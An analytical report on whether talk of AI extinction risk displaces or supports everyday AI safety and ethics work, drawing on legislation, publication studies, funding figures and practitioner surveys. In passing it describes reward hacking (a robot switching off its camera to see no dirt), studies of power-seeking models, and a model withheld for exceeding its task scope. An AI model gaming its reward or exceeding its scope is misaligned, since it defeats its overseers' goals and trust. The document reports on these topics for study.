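Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, used to argue that doom stories distract people from AI's present harms. He now says he was wrong about their effect on both individual opinion and the groups that lobby governments, because campaigners on present harms and on extinction have often benefited from each other's work, even when they refused to cooperate.

His main example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which came five months after the extinction statement and still dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending its provisions on both present harms and catastrophic risk. In this case, the progress of both agendas depended on whether the president wanted to regulate AI.

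Swoboda and colleagues cited California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill on catastrophic risk, and his approval of laws on deepfakes, as signs that extinction talk had not taken over lawmaking. But in September 2025 he signed another catastrophic-risk bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)). New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours for reporting.

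SB 53 did not repeal California's deepfake laws. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. In April 2025, Maryland passed a law that set up a group to study AI's effects on jobs, privacy and consumers, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), though consumer advocates complained that it favoured industry representatives. Still, even when a new law leaves existing ones in place, working on it can take time from other bills. A legislative aide who spends the spring negotiating SB 53 has less time for a bill on software that screens job applicants.

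U.S. federal documents about AI also mention present harms often. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Privacy came up in 184, fraud and manipulation in 160, and unfair discrimination in 87. Dangerous capabilities appeared in 123, while AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk closest to the doom story, appeared in only 38. The counts mix laws with bills that never passed, and most of the mentions are brief. They also combine the whole period, so they can't show whether attention to discrimination fell after 2023.

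Federal bills have since focused more on catastrophe. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, would have government-licensed private organisations assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require such assessments every six months (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)). If either became law, much of the new testing would be for catastrophic risk rather than bias or fraud.

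A federal law would directly replace rules on present harms if it overrode the state laws that contain them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act and two rival proposals would all leave stronger state laws in force. None of the three has passed, and Congress could add a clause overriding state laws during negotiations. AI companies might well ask for one in exchange for accepting the assessments. In that case the doom story would have helped bring about the deal, but the deal would include the override because the companies wanted to escape state rules.

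Europe offers a rough test of whether action on present harms increases when talk of extinction recedes. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for AI in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026)). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes, with approval, how policymakers moved away from existential risk at an international summit in Paris in 2025. If extinction talk had been holding back action on present harms, that shift should have made such action easier. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as part of an effort to simplify rules for business.

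## Where safety research effort goes and what "safety" comes to mean

Researchers choose their topics, and funders choose whom to pay, without waiting for a survey or a new law. If the doom story draws people and money away from ordinary problems, there should be some sign of it in publications and funding. Papers are an imperfect record of everyday safety work, because hardly anyone writes one about fixing a customer's bug, but they show which problems researchers thought were worth months of their time.

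Most of the argument is between "AI safety" researchers, who mostly study how to keep capable systems under control, and "AI ethics" researchers, who mostly study discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already does to people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints that divide the two groups: the distraction argument, and engineers' objection that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a model.

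### Many safety papers are about bad data

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) set out to correct the impression that safety research is only about extinction. They searched two scholarly databases on 1 November 2023 and followed the references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidate papers and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

The largest of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's eight groups was about noise and outliers. A typical problem is an image classifier that learns from wrongly labelled pictures or fails when a photograph is blurred. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, including what happens when an AI agent can rewrite its own code, which is much closer to the doom story. They conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety engineering.

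Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search helped to produce this result. It returned only papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". In machine learning, "robust" often just means that a method copes with bad data, so a search for it will return many papers about noise and outliers. They did remove papers whose stated motivation didn't include a need for safe AI, but many papers on noisy data could pass that test.

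The review also left out most preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong. AI labs often publish as preprints, and people who worry about extinction do much of their thinking on those forums, so including both would probably have made the field look more concerned with catastrophe. But the review excluded papers about a single application, such as a study of faults in one hospital's diagnostic tool, and these may be the closest that published research comes to everyday safety work.

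The review shows that plenty of research on ordinary faults existed by late 2023. It can't show whether that research was becoming a smaller share of safety work, especially since the search took place only five months after the extinction statement. Few researchers could have changed topic, finished a study and got it through peer review in that time.

### What the largest companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a later period and includes company preprints. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, with help from an AI model.

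The companies' safety research was increasingly about alignment and about testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. On misinformation, the companies had 8 papers and the universities 53, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions involved.

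The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those about making models more capable, not a share of their safety research. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, so the companies devoted a larger share of their published research to safety than the universities did. The keyword search also misses things. It used the term "addictive", so it might not find a study of teenagers who grow attached to a chatbot.

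The claim that most testing research concerns models before release rests on a footnote. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, sort the testing papers, and only around 15–35% dealt substantively with what happens after release. But both models left many of the papers unclassified, and Claude assigned most of its unclassified papers to the pre-release side only "when pushed". The footnote also describes the split as "roughly even" for academic and corporate research, which, taken literally, contradicts the 15–35%. It may mean that companies and universities had similar splits. If so, commercial incentives don't explain the split very well, since universities don't sell chatbots but have a similar split.

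Testing before release can also be everyday safety work. Checking whether a model gives dangerous medical advice is a routine job, whether an engineer does it a week before launch or a week after. But research that stops at launch misses problems that appear only in use, such as when an outside developer builds a product on the model and leaves out the usual safeguards.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the gap. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may invite lawsuits and lose customers, while outside researchers can't get the usage records they need to study the harm. Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, the view that the danger lies in the model itself rather than in how people use it. They say OpenAI's early research included misuse after release, and the company then moved towards existential risks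 and profitable applications.

This is close to a direct claim of crowding out, but Strauss and colleagues cannot separate the two causes, because both changed over the same years in the same companies. The universities' figure of 6% suggests that lack of access to data may matter at least as much as either cause, since academics who had no product to protect still published little on these subjects.

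Companies' publications can also differ from the work they do. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to user feedback, and they report a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company wanted to keep results from competitors. Teams also have little reason to publish routine fixes, such as repairs to a faulty filter. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although AI companies widely use both.

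An older count provides some evidence about motives. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They left out research on systems already in use, so their count can't confirm the gap that Strauss and colleagues describe. They included only work relevant to large-scale accidents and misuse, where the doom story should have had the most influence.

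Thirty-one of the 80 papers were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Only three studied whether models seek power. In one, researchers deliberately built a misbehaving model to study, and none dealt with controlling a model whose aims the developers don't trust. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes a chatbot more helpful to customers.

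If the companies had chosen their topics out of fear of extinction, they would probably have published more papers on power-seeking and control. Commercial usefulness explains the pattern better, at least for those two and a half years. The companies may have kept some of their work on catastrophe private, and their priorities may have changed since mid-2024.

### Two fields that rarely write together

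To measure how separate safety and ethics research are, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists to label 2,874 papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together. About 83% of the links were between people in the same community.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of these pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. The two groups are therefore further apart than chance would make them, though not enormously.

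The divide looks less severe on other measures in the study. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used words from both lists and so were not pure specialists. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller worry that contact depends too much on these few people. But with shuffled labels, the same 1% still lay on 53%. Most of that dependence seems to come from how academics collaborate in general, where a few people write with many others.

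In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyzed the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, this time including preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it dealt with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. In total, 95.4% of the papers scored below 3 on both, which placed them in a category called "disengagement".

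Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 covered the concerns of both fields without much discussion of how they conflict, 59 tried to join the fields around a common problem, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to make such an attack, but only about 1.5% of ethics papers did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on mislabelled images counts as disengaged even though there is no particular reason for it to mention extinction or racial justice. A paper that cites the other field only in passing also counts as disengaged. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers referred to the other field at least once.

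A figure like 95.4% also makes the scoring look more certain than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the AI model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't come from an independent check. The broad result would probably hold up under a stricter check, because so few papers were near the boundary.

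Even complete separation between the two fields would not mean that one was displacing the other. Heart specialists and skin specialists seldom write papers together, but that is not evidence that cardiology takes patients from dermatology. Separation may even limit displacement, since fields with different people, conferences and funders have less to take from each other. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem instead of relying on academia. If that ecosystem brought in new people and new donors, much of its growth did not take people or money from ethics research.

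The separation between the two fields does waste effort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both working on how to explain a model's decisions, on misleading benchmarks and on missing information about training data. Two groups may each spend a year on a problem that one could have solved with the other's help. Everyday safety work loses that time too, but the cause is poor communication, which existed before most people had heard the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

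### Whether ethics research lost ground

Testing whether safety research displaces ethics research requires following both over time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, examines 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers, while ethics research stayed at roughly 5–7%. Silva concludes that safety has overshadowed ethics and shifted political attention away from harms that affect the public now.

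The whole field grew quickly, which the shares don't show. These conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so even if ethics had fallen from 7% to 5%, the number of ethics papers would have roughly doubled, from about 490 to about 1,000. The sample's three conferences on ethics and society grew from 138 papers (2.0% of the total) in 2020 to 459 (2.3%) in 2025.

Ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew rapidly, but it could still have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise. Without the doom story, a young researcher who joined a safety group in 2024 might have joined a fairness group, or might have worked on something unrelated to either, such as faster chips. A better test would follow individual researchers. If people who published on fairness in 2020 switched to catastrophic risk after the extinction statement, and nobody replaced them, ethics research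 lost their effort. Roytburg and Miller's many mixed authors would be a good place to start.

The growth in safety papers may have other causes. Silva's definition of safety includes misuse and interpretability as well as loss of control. Once chatbots were in wide use, thousands of researchers could study how to trick them into giving forbidden answers, and they could find that interesting without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

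Silva also found that direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but in just 11% of safety papers. Race comes up in eight of the 2,182 papers on safety. Part of this difference comes from Silva's definitions. The AI models that sorted the papers had to give each one a single main class, and their instructions listed discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper about racist output from a chatbot would therefore usually count as ethics, even if its authors called it safety research.

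Silva put robustness in ordinary models into yet another class, reliability, and so would probably not have counted most of the papers on noise and outliers that dominated Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review as safety research. Safety looks like ordinary engineering in their review and remote from ordinary people in Silva's study, largely because the two define safety research differently.

Definitions of safety do less to explain why 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Tests that a computer can score overnight are cheap and easy to repeat, but they won't reveal that nurses at a busy clinic have stopped reading the model's warnings. Someone has to visit the clinic to find that out.

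### Who pays for safety research

Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the funding platform Manifund updated on 1 November 2026, lists what 13 donors and funds gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
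| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The real totals probably differ somewhat, because some funders give to each other and the bulletin counts that money twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has described its billion as going to "catastrophic risks", which could include risks other than AI.

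FAR.AI, which does safety research, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is more than 20 times the Algorithmic Justice League's 2023 grant from the Ford Foundation. Comparing two organisations doesn't show how funding differs between the two fields, though. Manifund's count covers only safety funding, and ethics researchers also draw on university salaries and public research grants, which a list of private safety donors would leave out.

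Even a large gap between the fields would not show that one had taken money from the other. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so an increase in its AI safety funding may come from another of those causes or from savings.

A real trade-off is more likely at the OpenAI Foundation, which funds work on biological and cyber threats, the safety of models, and how AI affects young people. It also has a separate programme for civil society. Its staff could plausibly move a million dollars from a study of teenagers and chatbots to a study of engineered viruses. As of November, the foundation had not published the list of AI grants it was finalising in June, so outsiders can't check whether it has shifted money in this way.

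Funders can also decide in advance which kinds of safety they will consider. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically filters out applications unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who wanted to monitor diagnostic software in hospitals would have to link that work convincingly to catastrophic risk or look for money elsewhere.

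### A word that different groups can share

Who gets through a filter like that depends on what "safety" means. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets different groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it is. A forest map might do this for loggers and birdwatchers, who use it for different purposes.

Wang compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated safety as protection from unintended harm in normal use, including discrimination. California's SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A hiring system that rejects qualified women could fail under the Blueprint but pass under SB 1047, and the reverse could be true of a model that treats every applicant fairly but might help someone attack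 a power grid.

The vagueness of "safety" can help everyday safety work. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered civil rights, job disruption and biological threats under one heading, so officials with different worries could support it. But an agency that wins a budget for "AI safety" because voters worry about deepfakes can spend the money on tests for biological weapons and still say it kept its promise.

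In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint from critics of the doom story that it has become too narrow. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child. People now also use it for adults at work, for a single incident and for leaving someone out.

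Fearnley and Habli start from the traditional engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that people who write about AI have since broadened the word to cover different kinds of harm (social injustice and human extinction) and milder ones, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot. Extinction is therefore as much an addition to the engineering definition as racial bias is.

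Both accounts can be right, because they describe different uses of the word "safety." Governments and institutes tend to list every harm they can think of when they define safety in public, while many researchers and funders use a narrower meaning when they choose what to work on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini saw a similar split when people accepted a broad definition but kept the label for catastrophic risks. None of the four philosophers and engineers counted how often people use each meaning. They argue from examples, so a critic could choose different ones.

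A very broad definition of safety can also crowd out routine work. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked people to imagine that America's workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. An inspector with all those duties would have less time to check whether the fire exits open. A five-person AI safety team responsible for everything from bioweapons to loneliness could likewise have less time for routine checks.

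Fearnley and Habli also see a benefit for routine work. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safety" can mean many things, they have to say which harms they considered, which they left out and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This extra documentation would help an engineer who takes over the product two years later.

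Other words can change meaning in ways that a count of papers would not show. Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be shaped before release, and less as a statistical pattern in how the model treats different groups of real users. A company could then publish as many papers about "bias" as before without anyone comparing the model's error rates for men and women after launch.

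### How a label attracts people

Jobs and reputations also depend on labels. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how people concerned with existential risk built a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

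They ask readers to imagine a computer science student who wants to know about the ethical consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads books about superintelligence, follows online debates about the future of humanity, and decides to work on AI risk. Later she takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and in her spare time reads papers from the same forums on making those models safer.

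This imaginary student is the best candidate for a case of crowding out in the literature on research effort. She began with a general interest in ethics, and a different student group might have led her to work on fair lending or medical errors. But she might also have ignored the subject and worked on something like making advertisements load faster. Ahmed and colleagues don't estimate which is more common, because they chose to describe one community in depth. A survey could ask safety researchers what they had planned to do before they heard of existential risk.

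Prizes and citations add to the attraction. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which rewards work on AI systems that accept correction from people, plans to give away at least $200,000 in 2026, and more than 100 people applied to its first round. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI average 78 citations, compared with 22 for academic papers. A doctoral student who wants others to read her work therefore has good reason to choose one of the subjects the companies publish on, which are mostly alignment and testing.

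### From remote worries to engineering tasks

The label has also brought people to problems that matter for ordinary products. In 2016 Dario Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the paper that turned philosophers' fears about superintelligence into a technical research programme. One of those fears was that a machine told to make paperclips would destroy everything else in the process.

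Amodei and his colleagues used a cleaning robot to explain five safety problems. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (negative side effects). If it earns a reward for seeing no dirt, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). Its owner can't watch it all day, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It needs to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). And what it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

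An engineer can work on any of these without having an opinion about extinction. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't keep to the scope of its task, the fault was similar to the broken vase. Strauss and colleagues think existential risk has too much influence on research, but they include reward hacking among the risks that companies neglect in products already on the market. In this case, people who worried about a distant catastrophe gave product engineers a name for a present fault and methods for studying it.

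This is the best example from research of crowding in, although it doesn't show how much of the work would have happened anyway. Engineers had studied changing data and unreliable machines for decades, and companies would have had to deal with chatbots that exploit their scoring rules once customers complained.

The five problems also cover only part of what goes wrong. The developers of the health-care model that underestimated Black patients' needs had given it the wrong target, a fault that a safety researcher would recognise. But to foresee whom that target would harm, the developers also needed to know about inequality in American health care. Ethics researchers are more likely to know about that, but they mostly write papers with each other rather than with safety researchers.

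## What AI product teams say gets in the way

Most people who build AI products work for banks, retailers, medical suppliers and software firms, often with a model that another company trained, and don't publish research on safety or ethics. Researchers have interviewed thousands of them about what stops them from working more carefully. The answers are fairly direct evidence of whether stories about AI's future take time away from everyday safety work.

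### One feature, from definition to repair

A firm that sells software to landlords might want a feature that reads tenants' repair requests and moves the urgent ones to the top of the list.

The team first has to decide what "urgent" means. A slow leak may cost the landlord the most money, but a broken boiler is worse for a tenant with a baby. Then it has to check the data. The firm has 50,000 old requests and knows how quickly a repairer came each time, but a fast visit is an unreliable sign of urgency. Some tenants got fast visits because they phoned every day, and a model trained on those response times would learn to favour people who complain. The same kind of mistake made a health-care model underestimate Black patients' needs. To catch it, somebody has to read a few hundred requests.

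The team writes test requests, some in broken English and some that mention a smell of gas only in the last line, and counts how often the feature ranks an emergency too low. It also red-teams the feature, which means deliberately attacking it to make it fail. It then documents what the feature is for, which data it was trained on and where it still goes wrong. If the underlying model comes from a supplier, the team may never find out what the supplier trained it on, and the team has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

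The firm releases the feature to one landlord first, while an employee still reads every request. A few weeks later, a tenant who wrote that her flat was "a bit cold" goes three days without heating. Her complaint reaches customer support, where someone has to realise that the ranking caused the delay. An engineer then adds similar messages to the data, reruns all the tests and records the change, but none of this work would impress anyone at a sales demonstration.

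Many teams skip some of these steps. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people in product management, the job of deciding what a product should do and getting it to customers. They asked what respondents had done to responsibly use generative AI, which produces new text, images or code.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Took steps to protect data privacy | 46.9% |
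| Asked about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Made the system more transparent, for example with documentation | 30.7% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited a generative AI tool | 25.4% |
| Did red teaming or similar tests | 14.2% |
| Nothing on the survey's list | 19.8% |

The figures are low partly because of who answered. Nearly a quarter of respondents were in product marketing, and the survey also accepted people who merely used generative AI in their daily work. People who only use a chatbot for tasks like drafting emails have little reason to do red-teaming.

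Even careful testing before release can miss a case like the cold flat. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and the interviewees lacked methods based on how real people use a product. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

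### What 161 studies found

Companies usually call this kind of work "responsible AI" (RAI), which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products. RAI also includes ethics policies and staff training, and it leaves out a lot of ordinary bug fixing, but it covers most of what the landlords' software team did.

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do this work. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

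Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them questions. The evidence in the review is therefore mostly what people said about their jobs. A developer may say her team runs a bias test before every launch because she has forgotten two launches when it didn't.

Most of the participants were also Western. About 80% of the papers include people from the United States, and only nine include anyone from Asia. (Elsewhere in the review the American figure is 38%, perhaps because it counts participants' countries differently.)

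Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Those who did test for bias tended to do so on their own initiative, after a public scandal, or because they had stumbled on a problem. A 2022 study led by Deng describes checks that began in "water cooler conversations".

From 2023 on, many interviewees described set procedures for fairness testing, and some developers said the testing had become a habit. Earlier studies found that documentation was often missing or depended on one motivated person, but some employers now include it in staff performance targets. Companies also created specialised jobs, such as AI ethics specialist and RAI software engineer, and teams began keeping databases of user-reported failures.

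Some of this change may come from whom the researchers interviewed. Once companies had hired fairness specialists, researchers could interview them, and a fairness specialist will nearly always describe a fairness procedure. The best check is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whether or not they had much experience of it themselves. That makes the rise in awareness fairly convincing, but the evidence that teams now do more testing is weaker because it mostly compares different people at different companies.

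### The obstacles people name

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Managers assign engineers to the model first, which leaves few people for fairness tests. Responsible AI staff often have to work to a timetable that a product team has already set, so they can only check for bias superficially. Leaders resist tests that would cost money or delay a launch. People who stay in these jobs often take on work outside their role and burn out, while some colleagues choose projects with better resources.

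Reorganisations break up the relationships that ethics staff rely on and erase what a team had learned, according to research by Sanna Ali and colleagues that Ren and colleagues summarise. Ali and colleagues also found that raising a concern becomes a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

More than 120 papers also report gaps in expertise and training. Some developers tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex. This often fails because other columns, such as job title, carry much the same information. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. More time wouldn't have helped these teams much without training in what the measures meant.

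Start-ups have more trouble than large companies. Keeley Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small firms recognised the value of checking for bias, but the pressure to survive kept them from doing much of it. Mona Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski found a partial exception in 2022 among German AI start-ups, where ethical practices succeeded if staff treated them as a shared responsibility and decided on them as a group, as German companies customarily do.

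Deng and colleagues list the pursuit of profit and the fast pace of the industry as obstacles, but not the doom story or the promise story. To win support for RAI, practitioners argue that better tools would make the work cheaper, that it protects long-term profit and reputation, that customers want it, and that the law requires it or soon will. The doom story isn't among their arguments either. If talk of extinction were taking up product teams' time, or getting them more time, somebody would probably have mentioned it in that many interviews.

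The evidence supports only "probably", because people rarely mention a cause that nobody asks about. The reviewers searched for terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "red team", but not for terms related to hype or extinction. A review can also omit a theme that appears in an individual study. For example, a 2023 study by Rik Wehrens and colleagues mentions the "promissory future" of health-care technology in its title, but Deng and colleagues cite it on job roles and explainability.

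Money isn't the whole explanation either. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI for fighting human trafficking (*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, 2026). They chose a field where nearly everyone shares a social purpose, so greed can't easily explain why some worries never affect the product.

Software of this kind may look for signs of trafficking in online advertisements. But some of those signs also appear in advertisements by people who sell sex by choice, and supposed signs of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. An investigator may see a useful lead in an advertisement that someone who supports survivors fears will send the police after the wrong person. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that professions and institutions shape which of these concerns people recognise as problems. Their interviewees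 were often sincerely committed to ethics, but only some concerns led to changes in the system, and the rest were scaled down or postponed.

This is what "situated" means in practice, and other researchers saw something similar among IoT developers. It also makes crowding out harder to detect. If an investigator never considers wrongful suspicion a fault in the software, nobody sets aside time to address it, so there is no earlier level of work to compare against.

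### Routine work grew while extinction talk surged

The review's dates allow a rough test. Extinction warnings surged in spring 2023, about when Deng and colleagues say practice moved from improvised to routine. If the doom story had taken much work away from product teams, researchers should have found procedures lapsing and specialists losing their jobs. They found that some responsible AI jobs were insecure, but overall they describe more procedures and more specialists.

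The main complaint, that RAI ranks below other development, also predates the surge. More than 120 of the 161 papers report it, but only 107 appeared in 2023 or later, so at least 14 of the 54 earlier papers must report it too. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues reported it in 2019, when few product managers were probably thinking about human extinction. The problem may have become worse since then, and the review gives no yearly figures that would rule this out.

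All of this is evidence against strong crowding out in product teams. But as with ethics papers, responsible AI work might have grown even faster without the doom story, since it had other strong reasons to expand. ChatGPT put AI into far more products, which gave companies more to test. The European Commission had also proposed its AI Act in 2021, and Deng and colleagues find that companies often write policies and hire staff when they merely expect regulation.

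Publication delays also complicate the timing. Several of the 2023 papers that describe the new routines came from a conference held that April, a month before the extinction statement, and their interviews took place earlier still. The change in practice had evidently begun before the surge, so it is hard to credit the doom story with crowding in safety work, and only the later papers can offer much evidence about crowding out.

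### Whether the promise story shortens deadlines

The promise story could crowd out testing by leading to earlier release dates. For that to happen, talk of a revolution or a race would have to make executives want products sooner and set earlier dates, and teams would have to drop tests to meet them.

There is good evidence for the last step. In 2024, for instance, AI professionals told Caitlin Lancaster and colleagues that they couldn't examine bias in any depth because of unreasonable time limits.

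For the earlier steps, the best evidence comes from the 25 American product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed alongside their survey. The product managers brought up the technology industry's "hype cycle" many times. They felt pressure to get products to market fast, which conflicted with slowing down to think about harm. One said that colleagues looking at their targets saw only "growth, growth, growth and speed, speed, speed". Another explained that promotions depended on shipping products, so delaying a release to test it also set back somebody's career.

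Smith and colleagues don't say how many interviewees brought up hype, and they don't quote anyone describing a schedule change caused by it. Google funded the study, and a large technology company circulated the invitation to take part. The study first appeared in January 2025, so its interviews are probably too old to reflect the much faster pace of releases in 2026.

Enthusiasm for technology may also crowd out responsible AI (RAI) work, even without deadline pressure. Deng and colleagues report that in several studies of Asian practitioners, many technically trained people were excited about technological progress and played down RAI. In a comparison by Di Di, Chinese practitioners hoped big data would narrow income gaps between regions, while Americans worried that it would deepen racial and gender inequality. These findings are the closest the review comes to the utopian story about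 AI. But the interviewees often pointed to employers that put innovation ahead of ethics, so their optimism may have come from the same culture that cut the testing.

Other sources assert a link between the AI race and rushed work more than they test it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares several companies and argues that even those with established rules, such as Microsoft, still face pressure to deploy quickly. Because it compares whole companies, it can't show whether a particular team lost testing time. Kroll and colleagues describe what they call a permanent rush culture, whose forms include talk of an "AI race", short release cycles, and unfinished "beta" products that customers come to depend on.

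In one historical case, a race between rivals directly cut safety work. The US Navy wanted the submarine *Scorpion* back at sea quickly because of the Cold War, so it shortened an overhaul by leaving out safety-critical work. The submarine sank in 1968 with everyone aboard. Investigators never agreed on why, so the missing maintenance may not have caused the loss, but there is little doubt that the Navy skipped it because of Cold War pressure.

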